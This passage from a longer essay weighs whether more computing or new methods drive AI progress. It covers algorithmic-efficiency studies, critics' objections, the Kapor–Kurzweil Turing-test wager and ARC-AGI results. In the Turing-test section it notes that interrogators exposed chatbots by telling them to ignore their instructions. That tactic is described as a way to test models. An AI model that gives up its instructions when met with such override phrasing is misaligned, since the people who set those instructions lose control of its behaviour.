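Researchers can check the missing-method version of the objection by estimating how much of the enormous improvement in neural networks between 2012 and 2026 came from new ideas and how much from extra computing. They fix a level of performance and track how much computing a network needs to reach it. If last year's methods needed a hundred units of computing and this year's need fifty, a year of new ideas was worth as much as doubling the hardware.

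### What a year of ideas is worth

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then took DeepMind's scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with quantities that grow over time:

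N′ = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D′ = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b, estimated from the data, measure how fast methods improve. Each year, a new network of a given size performs as if it were a little larger. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the two rates add, and the computing needed for a fixed score halves every 0.69/(a + b) years.

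Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore improved about 2.7 times a year, while the price-performance of AI chips improved about 1.5 times a year. Lanier's complaint that software hardly improves does not fit this record.

Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as about 22,000 times as much computing, if the trend held throughout, but the computing used in the largest training runs grew even more, by about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, extra computing accounted for a little under two thirds of the combined growth. Larger networks and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in predictions, according to a second calculation. But cheaper chips explain only a small part of the millionfold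 growth. If computing per dollar grew 1.5 times a year, it would have grown about 40 times over the nine years. Most of the rest came from companies spending more.

These figures are uncertain. Developers improved their methods and enlarged their networks at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate, and no model in the data shows a saving close to 22,000 times. The formula also assumes that every laboratory's methods were equally good in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate. The ranges in the studies he reviews run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about 10 times a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

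### A few inventions that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements directly instead of inferring their value from old results. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the network needed to reach the same error. Most improvements individually cut the computing needed by a factor of less than two. All the improvements since the LSTM, the type of network that the transformer replaced, together cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects predicts 21.7. Even with generous estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training text, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

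To find the rest of the 22,000, they trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at one level of error to 29 times at a lower one. This happens when a new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose that the old method's error, above the unavoidable minimum, falls as C^(−p) and the new method's as C^(−q), where C is computing and q is larger than p. Setting the two errors equal shows that the saving from the new method grows as

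C^(1 − p/q)

If p is three quarters of q, for example, the saving grows as C^(1/4), so with ten thousand times as much computing, the same invention gives ten times the saving.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² operations, the amount of computing a notable model used in 2023. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Factor saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain |
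|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,400 | 100% |

If these figures are right, one invention, which did not come from better chips, produced nearly three quarters of the gain. That supports the critics who say machines lack a necessary method. But the same invention produced a much smaller gain on a small computer, so its value also depended on the hardware.

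The result also undermines Kurzweil's treatment of discovery as an exponential trend. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same design every year with more and more computing. Measured against an LSTM, the company's efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at a constant factor of two because the design never changes. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress can therefore come from steadily increasing the computing used on one old idea, so the curve is no assurance that the next idea will arrive on time.

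This depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred thousand times below the scale in the table. A small error in either slope would change the 352 considerably. Ho's 22,000 is also still 6.5 times the total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from a large collection of test scores, but had too little data to check whether the gains depend on scale.

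Better training text may explain some of what is missing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took one public recipe for building a network and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained networks on different combinations. Six years of better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These networks were small too, and Patel and his co-author think a large network may gain less from carefully filtered text. They also argue that their measure leaves out the recipes' main benefit, which is to let developers use more computing at all. As networks grow, training tends to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research on network design consists of removing such obstacles.

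Studies of the most advanced models attribute most of their progress to extra computing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to extra computing and a factor of only 7.5 to methods that all developers share, though developers' private methods differ in efficiency by a factor of up to 61.

All these studies measure how much less computing a new method needs to reach a score that an old method could also have reached. This limitation matters for the qualitative-gap objection because no ratio can be calculated when a new method does something the old one could not do with any amount of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that algorithmic advances can also bring "qualitatively new capabilities", which efficiency figures leave out.

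### The falling price of a score

The price customers pay for a given level of performance has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

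Cheaper chips account for about 1.5 of the 13. The rest comes from both better methods and changes in the market, because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until their competitors catch up. That would fit Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but less than fivefold a year after two years. An earlier study by Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* (2025), tried to remove the effects of competition and hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the remaining improvement in efficiency was about threefold a year, mostly from distillation.

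Distillation means training a small network to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger network's performance and took about 3% of the computing to train. Distillation makes an ability much cheaper, but only after some expensive network has it. The fall in prices is therefore good evidence that abilities spread quickly, but weak evidence about how soon machines will gain the ones they still lack.

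### The transformer, reasoning and agents

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes in the dominant approach in the eight years after Google released BERT, a network that could classify text but couldn't write a coherent paragraph. A critic can fairly point out that nobody got from BERT to the models of 2026 by enlarging BERT. The three most important changes differ in whether they were qualitative leaps or better ways to use computing.

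The transformer came closest to a qualitative leap. An LSTM reads a passage in order and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory, so it gradually loses early details. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, and the network weights each by its calculated relevance. During training, a transformer can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM must process them one at a time. This made the transformer far better suited to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel. The transformer was a new method, and much of its value came from letting developers use more hardware.

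Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was less of a leap, because its main ingredients were old. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and by 2022 they knew that models gave better answers when they wrote out intermediate steps. Combining the two still sped up progress. Epoch AI finds that, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models gained 14 points a year on an index that merges many tests into one score, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for eighteen months its gains came from what it did after the first stage of training. This counts against the idea that progress only requires larger networks, although most of what OpenAI added was more computing, used for reinforcement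 learning instead of initial training on text.

Agents involve the least new theory. An agent is a model running in a loop. It issues a command, such as one to run a program or search a file, reads the result and chooses the next command. The software around the model can be quite short. Early versions in 2023 used much the same loop but soon drifted off task. The loop began to work because later models made fewer mistakes at each step and corrected more of them. Agents are mainly a way to apply more computing to a problem, as OpenAI did when it used about 10,000 of them to work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

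On this evidence, the critics who said a method was missing were right that hardware alone would not have been enough, but progress took fewer and more general ideas than most of them expected. None of the three ideas required a theory of human thought, and each became valuable mainly because computing was plentiful. The critics still claim that at least one more idea is needed, but they disagree about what it is.

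### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next in the physical world and what an action would change. He left Meta to build such models at AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end.

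His latest argument is a calculation. In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on 30 November, he said that a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the public text on the internet. A token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

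text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data through sight as the largest models' training text contains. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, so those bytes are not comparable with bytes of text. People blind from birth also grow up with ordinary human intelligence, although they still have touch, hearing and the ability to move around. The argument is also only about text, and developers already train models on pictures and video and let them practise with tools. Someone could accept LeCun's claims about text and conclude that present methods only need other kinds of data.

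LeCun's evidence from robots is stronger. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his prediction, made in Seoul in October, that the next breakthrough won't come from ever-larger language models. He pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have prepared. Machines can already prove theorems, so their limits in driving suggest that language isn't the hard part of intelligence.

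LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which AMI Labs is using, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). Such a network turns each part of a video into a list of numbers and learns to predict the later list from the earlier one. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study from late October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That is evidence against relying on size alone, though it would be stronger if a robot using such a model learned new tasks as quickly as a person does.

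LeCun's own record of predictions is mixed. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail at long answers, because a small chance of error at each token adds up. This argument assumes that models never notice their mistakes, but reasoning models often do. By October 2026 he was saying that today's AI replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Those are large exceptions, but his forecast that the physical world would be harder than language has held up well.

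### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need help from symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to variables. A person who understands the rule "double the number" can apply it to any number, whereas a network may learn to double the numbers in its training examples but fail on much larger ones. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with such rules.

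In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Large networks have improved a great deal since then, so the title was wrong as a forecast. Two months later he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet and named five things he thought AI would not do by 2029: explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. With three years left, he seems most likely to be wrong about the last item, since AI systems now produce enormous proofs in Lean, although he specified that the machine must handle arbitrary proofs. His prediction about the kitchen looks safest, for the reasons LeCun gives.

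Marcus can reasonably claim some of the mathematical successes for his own side. Lean is a symbolic program, so a network that searches for proofs and submits them to Lean is a hybrid. But the networks needed little symbolic help. Nobody built rules of reasoning into them, and Lean only checks the proofs they find.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite text of people who believe in scale, but Sutton does not think large language models are the way to human-level AI. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model also stops learning when its training ends. It can still take notes or reread a conversation, but its connection strengths don't change. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience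 to overtake language models. He would count that as another case of his lesson, because experience, unlike human writing, can grow with computing.

His prediction has partly come true. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is learning from experience, and it produced much of the progress after 2024. But this learning happens before a company releases the model, on problems its engineers have prepared. To test whether models can also learn while in use, Epoch AI built a benchmark in which a system plays a complex board game repeatedly and tries to improve. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from these attempts. People improve at a new game every few rounds, so this is a clear example of something a person can do and the models of mid-2026 did badly.

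### Sutskever and generalisation

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling are surprising because he did as much as anyone to make it succeed. He helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that another age of research would begin in 2026. He thought making models a hundred times larger would help but not transform what they can do.

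He thinks models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and knows every trick, while another student practises for a hundred hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Researchers do not know how to train a model that resembles the second student.

The amount of text that models need supports the objection. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would take about 450,000 years to read 20 trillion words. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and suspects that developers have mainly given them broader and better data. If so, a model may look general because its training covered nearly everything people test it on.

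The machine proofs of open conjectures in 2026 are evidence against a strong version of Sutskever's claim, since no training set contained them. They don't refute a weaker version. A machine can practise mathematics endlessly and check its own answers, so success there doesn't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of instruction. Sutskever's dates are harder to judge, because developers kept looking for new methods in 2026 but also kept buying chips in record quantities.

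### How many experts agree

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Seventy-six percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the missing-method version of the objection was a mainstream opinion among researchers.

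The survey is weaker evidence that the respondents were right. That depends on what "current approaches" means. Reasoning models were only months old when the survey appeared, and someone who thought of scaling as larger networks and more text could have correctly answered "unlikely", even if reinforcement learning later closed the gap. The respondents also came from a field that had repeatedly underestimated large networks. On the other hand, people at the companies that sell the models have an interest most academics don't share in saying that no breakthrough is needed.

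Sam Altman stated the opposite view most strongly in January 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues more cautiously that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress", but acknowledges that new algorithms and data matter too. People on this side usually expect ordinary research to supply whatever is still missing, as it supplied reasoning models, and some expect AI systems to do much of that research.

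A common objection to this optimism is that a model that requires millions of examples of every job would take years to learn them all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow progress but not stop it. If that is right, Sutskever's problem of generalisation could be real without being a barrier, because developers might solve it or work around it by producing more data.

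### Critics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter long believed that machine intelligence was possible but very far off. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might not want to play. Deep Blue proved him wrong. As late as June 2022, he called GPT-3 clueless in *The Economist*, noting that it gave a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time.

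A year later, he said in an interview that some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon far surpass people. He was shaken partly by the design of the networks. He had argued for decades that thought needs loops, in which a system represents and acts on itself, yet a transformer passes its signals in one direction for each token it produces. He had not expected such a simple design to do anything that looked like thinking. He could have defended his old view by pointing out that each new token goes back into the network as input, which is a kind of loop, but he did not.

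In 2008, Scott Aaronson wrote a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*. In 2022, he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a 2024 talk, he recalled that Kurzweil's method had once seemed foolish to him because it appeared to avoid the hard question of how to write the software, but he acknowledged that events had gone much as the method predicted.

These reversals show that two careful sceptics had badly misjudged how much simple networks could do. They don't show that Kurzweil's reasoning was right, because the software did not come from studying the brain.

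## Two tests meant to expose the gap

Claims about a missing method are easier to judge when a critic says in advance what machines will fail to do. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles in 2019 that people find easy, and argued that neural networks would not learn to solve them just by growing larger.

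### Kapor's bet against Kurzweil

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on *Bet 1*, the first entry on the Long Bets website. The money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins.

Kapor expected machines to fail for lack of human experience rather than facts. He could imagine one getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as an IBM computer did in 2011. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he argued that people's bodies, senses and feelings shape what they think and talk about. He also argued that people learn mainly through experience, and that most of what they learn this way is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. He thought a machine educated by reading, as Kurzweil planned, would know little about being human,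 and that a smart judge could expose it by asking about it.

Kapor's position is close to the in-principle version of the objection, since he doubted that a computer could have the relevant experiences at all. But unlike Searle, who thought a machine could pass the test and still understand nothing, Kapor predicted that it would fail, so a machine can prove him wrong by passing.

Kurzweil argued that written language can express the whole range of human thought. Because a judge can jump from physics to childhood memories to a joke, Kurzweil thought no set of tricks simpler than intelligence would let a machine pass "a properly designed Turing test". The machine has a harder task than the people, because it must invent a life story and keep it consistent, while they can tell their own.

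Kurzweil set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and one whose views lie in between. It chooses three judges and three human participants, called foils, whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

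The ranking condition is strict enough that even a perfect imitator could easily fail a trial by bad luck. If the judges could only rank the four at random, the computer would meet the condition just 56% of the time. A lot therefore depends on how many trials a computer has to pass, which Kurzweil's rules don't specify. The rules also exclude judges and foils whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even if they only used an external computer. The committee may find this exclusion hard to apply in 2029.

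### Five minutes and two hours

In 2014, the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, did not consider the bet settled, and expected a long period of dubious claims. Kapor didn't consider the bet settled either.

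Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a much more careful test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported their first results, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a longer version. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

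| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time, so people did worse than guessing against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that a model without a persona did no better than ELIZA and that success was still largely "about the tricks". He is right that the persona mattered a great deal. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't explain the result, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. That is a good answer to the charge that people will believe anything,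 but nobody had coached the human participants. Jones and Bergen admit that these participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

The results count against Kapor's argument more than against his bet. He expected judges to catch machines by asking about human experience, but this was one of the least effective strategies. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that models easily imitate talk about experience because their training text contains so much of it. People have evidently written down much of what Kapor considered tacit, or at least enough for a model to imitate a person in a short chat.

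The bet remains open because its interviews are much longer. In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would have about 176 messages, giving the judge many more chances to find a contradiction or return to an earlier answer. It is unclear how much the extra time would help. Among participants from the same recruitment website, interrogators chose Llama 65% of the time after five minutes and 56% after fifteen, but a difference of that size could be chance.

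The choice of judges may matter as much as the time allowed. Jones and Bergen used students and paid volunteers, who made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Kapor has a say in choosing the wager's judges, and he would presumably want people who know how language models fail.

Kurzweil can call for a session at any time if he raises the money for it. As of December 2026, there is no public report of a session under the wager's rules, and neither man appears to have conceded. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

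Even if Kurzweil wins his bet, a machine passing the test may not mean what he expected in 2002. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. A model therefore has to withhold many answers it could give, and a machine better than people at everything could fail by answering too well. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than raw brainpower.

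### Chollet's definition

Chollet wanted a test that did not depend on imitating people. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", as summarized by ARC Prize, the foundation that he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run his tests. On this definition, skill alone does not show intelligence, because a programmer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. A chess program that needs a hundred million games to reach a level that a child reaches in a thousand is less intelligent than the child, even if it later beats the child.

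In simplified form, each task in Chollet's measure contributes

difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information a system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalising to a task is harder when the solution differs more from anything the system has encountered. Chollet defined priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so he designed puzzles as a practical substitute.

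The puzzles make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. They require no language and hardly any knowledge beyond what small children have, such as an understanding of objects, numbers and simple shapes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid.

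In one puzzle from the public training set, every input is three squares by three and every output is nine by nine. The test input looks like this, with # for a coloured square and a dot for an empty one:

```
# . #
# . #
# # .
```

The examples show outputs made of nine blocks, each the size of the input. Some blocks are empty and others contain a small copy of the whole input. Comparing the two grids shows that the copies appear exactly where the input has coloured squares, so the input serves both as the pattern and as the plan for where to put it. Applying the rule gives:

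```
# . # . . . # . #
# . # . . . # . #
# # . . . . # # .
# . # . . . # . #
# . # . . . # . #
# # . . . . # # .
# . # # . # . . .
# . # # . # . . .
# # . # # . . . .
```

Most people see this puzzle's rule after a few examples. A network that had learned the rules of a thousand other puzzles could still fail, because this one uses a different rule.

### Three versions and what beat them

Two people who attempted the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For version 2, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle. A human score of 100% on the later versions therefore means that some people solved each item, not that a typical person solved them all.

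| Version | Date of result | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, test version | 75.7% | about $20 a puzzle |
| 1 | December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | roughly $3,400 a puzzle |
| 2 (March 2025) | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop | 54% | about $30 a puzzle |
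| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | about $14 a puzzle |
| 3 (March 2026) | March 2026 | Best models at launch | below 1% | — |
| 3 | By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |

For five years, version 1 was some of the best evidence for the missing-method version of the objection. By Chollet's figures, language models had grown about 50,000-fold since 2019, but size alone had raised their scores from zero to only about 10%. The Decoder reports his view that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the difference between memorised skills and the ability to handle new problems. Then o3, one of the first reasoning models, did nearly as well as people. Chollet called it a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks,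 but not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) concluded, "New ideas still needed."

Much of the progress on version 2 came from refinement loops. A model proposes a solution, often as a short program, runs it on the example grids, finds the errors and tries again. The examples let the model check its answers, much as Lean checks proofs. By March 2026, The Decoder considered both early versions effectively saturated, largely because of such scaffolding (the software that developers build around a model).

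Some of the gain may also have come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a Gemini model that used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours without being told them. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. This makes it harder to tell whether it was learning something new or recognising a familiar kind of problem, though it does not show that the model had memorised the hidden puzzles.

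Version 3 replaced the grids with 135 small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best human tester and ARC Prize squared the ratio, so a model that needed ten times as many actions scored 1%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could ruin a score under that baseline. The baseline is now the median player who finished the level. The launch scores are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, but the new baseline alone cannot explain a rise from below 1% to 99.9%.

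OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one set of runs, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In effect, it worked out the rules of each game and used them to plan.

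Developers outside OpenAI have also used this approach. In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed an agent called Tycho as scoring 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho had a language model write the rules of each game as a program and test them before planning. The public games are easier to score well on because developers can study them while they build an agent.

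Astra's two scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, programs that connect a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin (2026) credits the harness with the result in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The provider adapter does account for the last 37 points, but it improved Astra's memory without adding any knowledge of the games. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also play worse. Even with the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) puts at 7.8%.

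Pixel Magazine also reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) felt vindicated that an OpenAI model was building explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had long said AI needed. He was right that such models are useful, but Astra appears to have produced its own notation as it played, which gives less support to the idea that engineers must build symbolic rules into a network.

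### What Astra's score leaves out

Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and won in fewer moves than most people need, which refutes the claim that machines can only repeat what they have practised. The better run cost about $340 a game, if the hidden games in the test were half of the 110 that ARC Prize has not published. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they finished. AI prices have fallen so fast that this difference probably won't last.

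A more lasting problem is that the score measures only part of Chollet's definition. His formula divides by all of a system's priors and experience, but ARC Prize counts only the actions taken inside each game. A model that had practised on a huge number of similar games might need very few actions in a new one, but it would still be an inefficient learner overall. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much earlier practice helped it. The result therefore doesn't resolve Sutskever's doubt about generalisation, which is that models need far more practice than people do.

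Each game also has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas a new job or a scientific problem often offers neither. ARC Prize gives this as a reason for "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched version 3, it had already warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Kurzweil complained in his 2005 book that people regard AI as whatever machines cannot yet do. Once a method works and people understand it, they stop thinking of it as intelligence. He compared this with Dr Watson, who decides that Sherlock Holmes's deductions weren't so clever once Holmes has explained them.

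The complaint is fair when a critic calls an ability the mark of intelligence and then drops that standard once a machine meets it. But sometimes a machine's success shows that the test measured the wrong thing. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't do anything except play chess, so people had good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

The Turing test now has a similar problem, because interrogators reward ignorance and slang. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark, which seems reasonable if the aim is to measure intelligence. But it would be unfair for someone who once thought machines could never converse convincingly to say now that this ability never mattered. Kapor and Kurzweil avoided this by writing down their rules 27 years before the deadline. Kurzweil has since changed his marker for human-level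 AI from passing the Turing test to matching the best humans at everything. That makes his 2029 prediction harder to fulfil, so he can hardly have made the change to protect his forecast.

Chollet has mostly been fair too. He has kept the same definition since 2019, treated each pass as real progress and changed his forecast when machines improved faster than he expected. In December 2024 he also set an end point for the series, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

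Chollet's method has a built-in bias, because ARC Prize designs each version around what current models do badly. A score near zero at launch is therefore weak evidence of how far machines are from human intelligence in general. How long each version lasts is more informative. Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 about one, and version 3 just over five months. The times have shortened partly because AI companies now pay attention to the scores, but the puzzles are clearly no longer a lasting obstacle.

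ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended invention and self-improvement. Both abilities are worth measuring, but most people can't invent something important on demand, and nobody can redesign their own brain. A machine could therefore fail these tests and still be as capable as an ordinary person. If critics cited such a failure as evidence that machines had not reached human level, Kurzweil's complaint would be justified.

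## From human level to far beyond it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who did more than anyone before Kurzweil to spread the word "singularity", expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly" superhuman, and thought a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind first.

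Kurzweil's critics raise the qualitative-gap objection because they doubt that speed can turn a computer into something like a human mind. Vinge had a similar doubt about the next step, using speed to turn a human-level mind into a much greater one.

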